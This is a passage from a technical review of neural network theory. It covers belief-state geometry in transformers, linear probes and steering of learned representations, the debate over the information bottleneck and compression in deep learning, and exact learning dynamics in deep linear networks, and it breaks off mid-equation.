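### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on a process called Mess3. Mess3 resembles the example above but has three states. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own token with probability 0.85. A belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three.

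The set of beliefs a predictor can reach is a fractal. Each token has a fixed rule for updating beliefs, so the beliefs that follow an "A" form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole set, as do those that follow a "B" or a "C". Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on.

Shai and colleagues ran the network on all possible inputs and calculated the correct belief for each. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities in each belief from the final-layer activations. With this probe, they found a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space on which the activations reproduced the fractal.

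A regression with 64 inputs can overfit, so they ran several controls. When they fitted it on a random 20% of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't simply come from the architecture.

Experiments on Mess3 can't show that a network tracks more than the next token, because beliefs about the process's hidden state and next-token probabilities can be converted linearly into each other. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs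 (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). However, no single layer represented the beliefs well, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers, which also gave the regression several times as many input variables.

### Processes with independent parts

The number of probabilities needed to specify a joint belief grows quickly with the number of processes. Two two-state processes have four joint states, so a joint belief takes three numbers (the fourth follows because they add up to 1). If the processes are independent, two numbers are enough, one for each process. For example, if the first is in state A with probability 0.74 and the second with probability 0.6, both are in state A with probability 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.444.

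The difference in dimensions between a joint belief and separate beliefs grows with the number of processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined three Mess3 processes with two of a related kind whose hidden state also takes three numbers to describe. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10. Each combination of the five outputs became one of 432 tokens, whose labels did not reveal the individual outputs.

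Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the residual stream from about 100 to 11. By the same measure, the theory predicts 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one. The five parts also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

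The network already separated the parts in its token embeddings. These embeddings used about 12 dimensions, the number needed if each of the five outputs has its own subspace, with two dimensions for each of the three outputs that have three possible values and three for each of the two outputs that have four.

Storing a separate belief about each process loses no information as long as the processes update independently once the token is known. To break this condition, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. A token that is very unlikely under one process may then be noise, so it is weaker evidence about the other four. The ideal beliefs therefore become correlated, and storing them separately loses information.

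With 20% of tokens replaced, the network's representation still ended up close to the factored prediction. With more noise, it first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps and expanded only later. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are inherently biased toward factoring, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. This bias may reflect a more general tendency to learn the strongest patterns first, as in the staircase in modular addition, since each part's own history is presumably a stronger signal than the correlations between parts.

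### From decoding beliefs to editing them

The evidence so far starts with linear decoding, which can't show that a network uses the information a probe finds. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of simple agents, each of which receives the other's output as its input. They proved that an observer who sees every token they exchange can track a separate belief about each agent. In a transformer trained on these tokens, linear probes recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.99.

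That figure is less impressive given that probes on the untrained network already reached an R² of at least 0.83 when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles. This is probably because the beliefs depend mostly on the last few tokens, which probes can recover even from a random network, as with the sparse autoencoders trained on random language models.

The editing experiment is more convincing. Ehrlich and colleagues took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into that agent's subspace. The theory gives the exact next-token probabilities expected if only this belief changes. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original output and this target. Writing in a belief partway between the old and new ones produced intermediate predictions, so the network hadn't just memorised a response to each belief.

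To find where to write the belief into the activations, they had to predict activations from beliefs instead of inverting the probe. The probes sometimes relied on low-variance directions that had little effect on the output, as did the birth-year probes that Emneby and colleagues tested.

In two loops that contained a different kind of process, the edits closed 69–90% of the gap in three cases but moved the output further from the target in the fourth. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation for this failure. They also made the edits after the last layer, where almost the only step left is turning the activations into token probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that the final readout uses the beliefs, but not how the earlier layers update them.

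The theory also predicts that a network will use more dimensions when one agent's tokens are hidden, because the observer can no longer keep the two beliefs separate. This prediction doesn't depend on decoding, and it would be hard to guess without the theory. In one family of processes, hiding the tokens raised the number of dimensions that an ideal predictor's beliefs need from 8 to about 22. In trained networks, the average rose from 16 to 27 or 28, and the network that received less information used more dimensions in all ten comparisons.

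### Whether prediction requires a belief state

Computational mechanics specifies the information an optimal predictor needs, but not how a network must store it. Shai and colleagues (2024) cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory therefore doesn't explain why training finds solutions with linear geometry.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, object that next-token training doesn't guarantee belief states. A recurrent network has to compress the past into a state of fixed size, but a transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens. It therefore faces no inherent pressure toward compression, the central idea of the information bottleneck. The bracket networks, for example, look up the partner bracket instead of carrying the whole stack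 forward.

Teoh and colleagues add a second training objective, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token. They prove that a transformer that fully meets both objectives has a belief state in its final layer. When both objectives are met, the current activation is enough to predict a token, update the activation and repeat, so it must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

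This is consistent with the experiments, which show that ordinary training often produces belief states on small processes. But it means we can't assume that a language model has them just because it predicts well.

### Text with no known generator

Calculating the correct beliefs requires knowing the process that generated the data, and nobody knows such a process for English. In principle, a hidden Markov model with enough states, perhaps infinitely many, can generate any text. That makes the theory very general but hard to test. Shai and colleagues note that the beliefs for a realistic text would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could store them only in a compressed form, which the theory does not yet describe.

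One way around this is to prompt a model with output from a known process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the beliefs from the models' activations with a peak R² of 0.83–0.99. In many of these processes, beliefs contain more information than the next-letter probabilities, and in those cases the activations usually predicted the beliefs better than the probabilities did.

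But part of that score doesn't depend on the models having learned the process. When Balcells and colleagues gave the models purely random letters, probes could still recover much of what the full process would imply about those letters. The models also predicted less accurately than an ideal observer. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

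Balcells and colleagues also wrote new beliefs into the last ten positions. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the predictions close to what the new beliefs implied, while writing in random beliefs did not. They point out that a belief includes the next-letter probabilities, which alone may account for the effect.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead built a hidden process into ordinary prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. The active direction followed a Markov chain arranged in a ring. At each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Because Jerpelea knew both the chain and the writing model's probabilities, Jerpelea could calculate the ideal beliefs exactly.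 A new transformer then learned from the text alone.

A probe recovered the ideal beliefs from the new transformer with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight writing styles, and only the difference of 0.08 reflects what the model learned about the ring. This difference was absent before the first switch in each document, as expected, because information about the ring helps only after the direction has changed.

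In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B without planting any structure in it. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder features that write to similar parts of the residual stream and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. Such a shape could arise even if each feature covered only its own region and nothing represented a mixture, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did.

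Of 13 candidate groups, five passed this test on at least one of two kinds of samples. Only one of the five also scored well when Levinson steered the model from corner to corner. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, although a second language model couldn't reliably identify the second-person corner. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of a random group. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary. So far they are the only ones here about variables the researcher neither supplied nor planted.

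### Circles from word statistics

Another approach is to derive the geometry from statistics that researchers can measure in real text. Language models arrange the months in a circle, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to how often pairs of words appear near each other. They start with word embeddings, simple models that give each word a fixed vector. Training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate the words' association,

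Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities.

Suppose the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount doesn't change their association. A made-up example with four seasons shows why this symmetry leads to a circle. Each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these associations as their dot products, and they lie on a circle in calendar order.

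In general, each row of the table of associations is the previous row shifted by one place. The mathematics is the same as in modular addition, and the coordinates of the word vectors are again sines and cosines. If the association fades exponentially with distance in time, the wave that repeats n times a year has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly the association fades. With σ = 1, which corresponds to fading over about six months, the twice-yearly wave is about half as large as the yearly one. The two strongest directions therefore show a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve instead. A linear probe can still read off the year, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line.

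When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which is also a common verb). The months' co-occurrences with other words contain the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. The circle therefore depends on a large part of the vocabulary.

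Karkada and colleagues prove these results only for word embeddings. The geometry in language models matches the predictions well, but language models also use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' representations becomes more circular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't cover this.

Researchers can't change the order of the months in English, but Jerpelea's experiment comes close, since the eight directions were related only through the ring. The experiment concerns how the eight states themselves are arranged, which is different from the geometry of beliefs about them. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order. However, Jerpelea noticed that activations retain a trace of the previous state. Because that state was always a neighbour, the trace alone would produce a ring.

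In text from before the first switch, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions. But a circle in the correct order still explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders has to be 2/7, or 29%, so the effect is small, though unlikely to be chance. Neither of the two control transformers showed the effect. Jerpelea did no interventions, so it is unknown whether the transformer uses the ring.

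### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such curves affect a model's answers. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32. They fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through the seven averages, and another through the seven average sets of answer probabilities. The model's leftover probability tends to go to neighbouring days, so the answer probabilities also form a loop.

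Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When Wurgaft and colleagues measured straight-line distances between the activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

Ordinary steering moves the activations in a straight line, which cuts across the loop. The probability then jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. Steering along the curve moved the answer through the days in order. On a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones, steering weekdays along the curve scored 0.34, compared with 0.93 for the straight line. Months, letters of the alphabet and ages gave similar results.

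Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the average activations for the days in between. To avoid this problem, Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They started from a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to follow the fitted curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

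A two-dimensional version of the experiment used prompts that listed words in the order of a random walk on a five-by-five grid. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions across the grid in that direction and barely changed their position in the other. The words were otherwise unrelated, so the model had learned the grid from the prompt alone.

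## The information bottleneck and learning as compression

A belief state keeps everything about the past that helps predict the future, but a good representation should also leave out whatever doesn't help. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000, measures in bits how well a representation does both. Tishby and others later proposed that this kind of compression explains why deep learning works. Researchers have argued ever since about whether trained networks compress their inputs and how to measure that compression.

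### Paying for prediction in bits

The idea comes from Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory, which deals with messages that may contain errors. The rate is the number of bits sent, and the distortion is the average error. Reporting a fair coin toss perfectly takes 1 bit. If the receiver tolerates errors in 10% of tosses, a long series needs only 0.53 bits per toss.

The information bottleneck measures distortion by how much information about a chosen target is lost. The best representation minimises

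I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

where X is the input, Y is the target to predict and Z is the representation, such as a layer's activations. I(X;Z) is the number of bits Z carries about the input, which counts as a cost. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits it carries about the target. The constant β sets how many bits of cost one bit of prediction is worth.

Suppose X is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and Y is whether X is odd or even.

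| What Z records | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X itself | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Whether X is above 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying X stores 2 bits to predict 1, while keeping only the parity stores 1 bit to predict the same bit, so copying is never the best choice. If β is below 1, the predicted bit has less weight than the stored bit, so the best representation records nothing.

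The information plane plots I(Y;Z) against I(X;Z), and the best achievable representations form a frontier on it. No representation can lie above the line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z), because Z contains information about Y only through X. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can lose information but not add any.

In the parity example, the frontier follows this line up to 1 bit. It falls below the line when the target is uncertain. If Y has a 10% chance of being the wrong parity, recording the parity still requires 1 bit about X but gives only 0.53 bits about Y. Noisier records of the parity are slightly more efficient, but none gives more than 0.64 bits about Y for each bit about X.

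### The claim of two phases

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that the layers of a deep network learn to approach this frontier. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the main experiments in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small networks, at most 12 units wide, to give a yes-or-no answer about each of 4,096 equally likely 12-bit patterns. The units used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

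Fifty networks with different starting weights followed similar paths through the information plane. Their layers gained information about the answer during a fitting phase of a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. The trained layers ended up close to the theoretical frontier.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022) attributes the compression to the noise in SGD. Once the error has stopped falling quickly, the average gradient is small compared with its variation between batches. The weights then wander among settings that fit the data, which supposedly erases details of the input that the answer doesn't depend on. In experiments across a range of batch sizes, the gradients became noisy at about the time compression began.

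The theory was attractive because it also suggested that networks generalise because they forget irrelevant details of the training examples. But in networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the answer, which Shwartz-Ziv describes as overfitting.

### How bins can create compression

A trained network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that this makes the true value of I(X;Z) useless for tracking learning. With tanh units and almost any weights, each of the 4,096 patterns has its own activation vector, so I(X;Z) is 12 bits throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. The measured drop must therefore come from binning the activations.

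A single unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose its input x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and it computes tanh(wx) or ReLU(wx). The table gives the measured information about x, in bits, as the weight w grows.

| | w = 0 | w = 0.05 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, bins 0.2 wide | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| tanh, bins 0.001 wide | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU, bins 0.2 wide | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

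At w = 1, the tanh unit's four activations fall into four different bins. At w = 3, the inputs 1 and 3 give 0.995 and almost exactly 1, which share a bin. The same happens on the negative side. The measured information drops from 2 bits to 1, although the activations are still different and narrower bins show no loss. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep moving apart as w grows.

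In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues analysed a similar unit and then repeated the original experiment. Their tanh networks compressed, but in their ReLU networks, information about the input rose throughout training. Using another method to estimate information, they found the same difference in larger networks that classified handwritten digits.

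They also tested whether compression explains generalisation. Linear networks did not compress, and some generalised well while others overfitted. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed and still overfitted. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, though it could still help in some cases.

The explanation based on SGD noise fared worst. When Saxe and colleagues removed this noise by training on the full dataset at every step, tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Gradients also switched from steady to noisy in networks that never compressed. The argument itself has a gap, since random wandering might produce a wide spread of weights across many training runs without making any one of the resulting networks uncertain about its input.

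One result in "On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" (Saxe et al., 2018) supports part of the original idea that networks learn by compressing their inputs. A linear network was trained on 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. During training, its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its total information about the input did not fall. The network discarded irrelevant information while fitting the data rather than in a separate phase.

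### Noise inside the network

Adding noise to the activations, like binning them, gives a finite value for I(X;Z). But if the noise exists only in the calculation, its size is arbitrary. For example, rescaling a hidden unit of the XOR network can double the unit's activation without changing the function the network computes. Noise of a fixed size then blurs the activation less, so the measured information goes up. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks with the same problem.

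Goldfeld and colleagues instead add noise to the network itself, so that it affects later layers during both training and use. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work, which used binning or noise only in the measurement. A network that classifies handwritten digits made about 50 errors on 10,000 images, both without noise and with a small amount (standard deviation 0.05).

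In a noisy version of the original tanh network, I(X;Z) did fall during training, because the activations for inputs with the same answer moved closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned measurements track the same clustering in ordinary networks. The earlier experiments had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the activations.

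Clustering doesn't seem to be essential to good generalisation either. When Goldfeld and colleagues kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops units from saturating, the compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the test loss started to rise while two layers were still compressing. One percentage point on a toy task is weak evidence that compression does harm, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that good generalisation requires compression.

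### Replies and a revised theory

Shwartz-Ziv replies that a fixed noise level works badly when activations vary greatly in size, and cites later studies that found compression with ReLU, including experiments on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one study, Chelombiev and colleagues adapted the measurement to the range of the activations. They found compression in some ReLU-like networks but not in others, depending on the starting weights, and networks that compressed more in the last layer tended to generalise better. Another study found compression in ReLU networks only when training included weight decay.

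Shwartz-Ziv also lists Goldfeld and colleagues among those who observed compression with ReLU. They found compression in a two-unit network with leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, but found almost none in their ReLU version of the original network.

These replies show that compression can occur with activation functions other than tanh, but they don't show that training generally has two phases. Whether researchers see compression depends on the network, the weight penalty and the measurement. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites a 2022 review by Geiger that found the choice of estimator profoundly affected the results.

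Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, respond by changing the quantity. Their version is based on synergy, the information that inputs provide together but not separately. For N input features they define it as

Syn = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X without feature i; Y) + I(feature i; Y)]

XOR is the standard example of synergy. Neither input alone gives any information about the output Y, but together they give 1 bit, so the synergy is 1 bit. If Y copies the first of two independent inputs, the synergy is 0. If both inputs are identical copies of Y, the synergy is −1 bit because both provide the same information.

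Westphal and colleagues argue that functions with more synergy generalise better. They redefined the bottleneck's complexity term using synergy, with extra weight on correct predictions. The new term fell late in training for all five activation functions they tested, including ReLU, while the original term fell only for tanh. They saw consistent behaviour in larger image networks and in the language model BERT.

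This doesn't settle the original dispute, because a fall in the new quantity isn't evidence that I(X;Z) falls. Westphal and colleagues also still estimate information by binning. Their measure relates the network's inputs to its outputs, so it gives a single path for the whole network and can't show which layer discards information.

### Measuring compression in language models

Researchers had only partly confirmed the two phases, and mainly on tiny or specialised networks, according to *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*. Binning every unit takes too much memory in a large language model. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used a cheaper method called the soft-entropy estimator. It works in four steps:

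1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points and measure the vector's cosine similarity to each.
3. Turn the similarities into 100 probabilities that add up to 1, with the nearest points getting the most.
4. Average these probabilities over all the vectors in a layer and calculate the entropy of the result.

Repeating the last step with only the vectors that belong to one token gives the entropy for that token. The mutual information is the overall entropy minus the average of these per-token entropies. For example, if there are two reference points and two equally common tokens, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for one token and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, the overall average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each token's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the directions carry 0.53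 bits about the token. Conklin and colleagues divide the entropies by the largest possible value and average over layers.

The proper input X for a language model is all the text so far, but most long passages occur only once, so their probabilities can't be estimated. Conklin and colleagues therefore used only the last one to four tokens, an approximation they call n-gram back-off. For Y they used the same number of following tokens. In "the cat sat on the mat", the one-token labels at "sat" are "sat" for X and "on" for Y. The two-token labels are "cat sat" and "on the".

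They applied this to versions of the language model OLMo2 7B saved during training, using 10,000 samples of web text. Early in training, information about both the current token (the input) and the next token (the output) rose. Then, as the loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. With labels of three or four tokens, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because preceding and following passages are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The overall pattern also appeared on two other datasets and with 50 reference points instead of 100.

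The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the expansion, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z). Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because in the Pythia family, which trained on far less text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suspect that how far a model compresses depends on its size relative to the amount and complexity of its data.

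### Compression and performance

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families. They measured how strongly each quantity correlated with average performance on six benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

| Quantity | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
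| Ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The correlation of 0.08 was not statistically significant. The ratio is the paper's measure of how well a model compresses, with 1 as the ideal. It predicted performance even though it was calculated from general web text, not the benchmarks.

Conklin and colleagues measured preference information using prompts with two answers, one of which human raters had preferred. They calculated how much information a model's activations contained about whether an answer was the preferred one. This measure was the best predictor of benchmark performance, but that may have little to do with compression. They note that the preferred answers are often more relevant or more correct. A model that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one would presumably do well on both the preference measure and the benchmarks. On instruction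 following alone, the correlation was 0.39 for preference information and only 0.07 for the ratio.

### Whether the compression is optimal

Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models learn an optimal compression of their training data. They judge this by how close the models come to the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), which they acknowledge is generally looser than the true frontier. They could calculate the frontier numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They defend using the line on the grounds that the models keep far less information than the amount at which the frontier levels off.

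The uncertain parity example shows why that isn't enough, since its frontier lies below the line from the start. The next words of a text are also uncertain, but some of their properties are easy to predict. For example, a French sentence usually continues in French, so the frontier for text may run close to the line at first. Nobody has calculated where it runs. A model near the line is at least as near to the true frontier. If a model falls short of the line, the reason could be the model itself or the unpredictability of language.

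Sparse data can also make models look closer to the line when labels are longer. Models appeared closest with labels of three or four tokens. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each would belong to a single activation vector, and so would each sequence that follows. The estimates of I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) would then have a ratio of exactly 1, whatever the model had learned. Conklin and colleagues warn that the four-token estimates are unreliable because the data are sparse, and some of them cross the line, which true values can't do. They consider the estimates for up to three tokens robust.

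Using short contexts also makes it hard to tell whether a model has forgotten anything. If a model at first represents the word "bank" in much the same way everywhere, and later represents it differently in texts about rivers and money, the activations for "bank" spread out. They then carry less information about which token it is, so the measured I(X;Z) falls even though the model represents more about the text. Larger models devote a smaller share of their information to the current token and more to its context, which fits this explanation. The same could happen with four-token labels, because the models process up to 512 tokens. Using the full context as X would bring back the original difficulty, because that context completely determines the activations.

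### Information that survives to the output

If networks kept only the information a task requires, the last layer should contain no irrelevant details. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested this on three models that answer questions about images. They asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", whose answer needs only 1 bit, and requested a one-word reply.

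Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about simple computer-generated scenes, including the colours and the number of background objects. Probes on only the scores for "yes" and "no" mostly recovered properties that affect the answer, such as how blurred the image was. But probes that used more of the highest scores over the model's vocabulary reliably recovered details the question hadn't mentioned, such as the sphere's size and material. The model computes these scores from its last layer, so by the data processing inequality the last layer must also contain those details.

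This isn't necessarily a failure to compress. As Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, the bottleneck is defined for a particular target Y, while a general-purpose model has to be able to answer follow-up questions about the same image. It is unclear what Y should be for such a model. The residual stream also makes it easy to carry information forward.

Even where later layers lose information, training may not be the cause. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image networks. In seven of them, the share of variance recovered fell from about 100% in the first layer to 10–40% in the last. But a layer with fewer outputs than inputs often has to lose information, whatever its weights are. When the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, recovery improved in some networks and worsened in others,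 so training doesn't consistently make layers discard more of their input.

### What a bit count leaves out

Mutual information doesn't depend on how a representation arranges what it stores. Suppose a unit's activation equals its input, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. No single cut-off separates odd inputs from even ones. If 1 and 3 instead produce lower activations than 2 and 4, one cut-off is enough. Both versions carry 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about its parity, but the next layer needs much less computation to extract parity from the second.

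For the same reason, bit counts can't identify a procedure. The two XOR networks, for example, would share a point on the information plane.

The 50 original networks reached nearly the same points with almost unrelated weights, and Shwartz-Ziv concludes from this that interpreting single weights or neurons in such networks is meaningless. This conclusion does not hold for neural networks in general, because researchers have explained individual neurons in networks trained on modular addition, even though the frequencies vary from network to network.

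## Solvable models from statistical physics

The information bottleneck describes what a good representation would keep, but not how training would produce one. Physicists often simplify a system until they can solve its equations, then check how much of the solution holds for the original system. For neural networks, the standard simple case is the deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no ReLU or other nonlinear function between them.

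### Strong patterns first

A linear network with two layers computes y = W₂W₁x. The second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, since the product of two matrices is another matrix, but it changes how the network learns because the output now depends on products of weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the course of training step by step.

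They split the task into modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the modes and the strength s of each. Suppose a network has to learn two numerical properties of a robin, with input (1, 0), and a canary, with input (0, 1). The correct outputs are (2.5, 1.5) for the robin and (1.5, 2.5) for the canary. The mode with strength 4 gives (2, 2) for both birds. The mode with strength 1 adds (0.5, −0.5) for the robin and (−0.5, 0.5) for the canary.

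For each mode, let w₁ be the weight from its input pattern to the hidden layer and w₂ the weight from there to its output pattern. The strength the network has learned so far is a = w₁w₂, and the error is proportional to (s − a)². Gradient descent in very small steps gives

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a), τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

where τ is a time scale that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both a. The product rule says that da/dt = w₂ dw₁/dt + w₁ dw₂/dt, which becomes

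τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution, starting from a small value a₀, is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

The mode grows slowly at first because a is small, and slowly at the end because s − a is small. It reaches half its strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Starting from a₀ = 0.01, this takes 0.75τ for the mode with s = 4 and 2.3τ for the mode with s = 1.

| Time (in units of τ) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
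|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with s = 4 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 3.53 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Mode with s = 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

At time τ, the network gives nearly the same answer for a robin and a canary. It learns to tell them apart only later. The loss drops, levels off and drops again, as it does in modular addition.

This order comes from the second layer. With a single layer, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and both modes, starting from zero, would reach half strength at 0.69τ. With two layers, each weight's growth rate is proportional to the other weight, so strong modes reach half strength sooner. Smaller starting weights increase the separation. From a₀ = 0.0001, the half-strength times are 1.3τ and 4.6τ.

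The derivation assumes squared-error loss and steps small enough to treat training as continuous. The inputs must be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which researchers can achieve with a rescaling called whitening. The starting weights must also line up with the modes, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer and is learned independently of the others. Real training starts from random weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a good approximation for linear networks when those weights were small. It also roughly matched a tanh network on the same task, although they warned that this probably depends on the task.

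The theory also predicts which solution training reaches. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network learns only the strongest modes. With one hidden unit, for example, the bird network would never learn to tell the two birds apart. Training can slow down near other solutions, but none of them is stable.

Deep linear networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, much as children do when they learn about kinds of things, and *Neural networks* (2023) describes these networks as a qualitative model of that development. This tendency may also help a network generalise, since a network that stops training early has learned the strong patterns and little of the noise. Simon and colleagues list several factors that strengthen the tendency, including small starting weights, weight penalties and greater depth. Many theorists study linear networks to understand depth,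 and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats them as a tractable model of how it affects learning.

### Lazy and rich training

A linear network can't show how a nonlinear one comes to learn particular features. To study nonlinear networks, theorists often let the number of units in each layer go to infinity so that they can describe the population of units statistically. But there are two ways to take this limit, and in one of them the network learns no features.

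The difference comes from the scale of the output. Take a network with one weight and the output

f = c(w² − 1)

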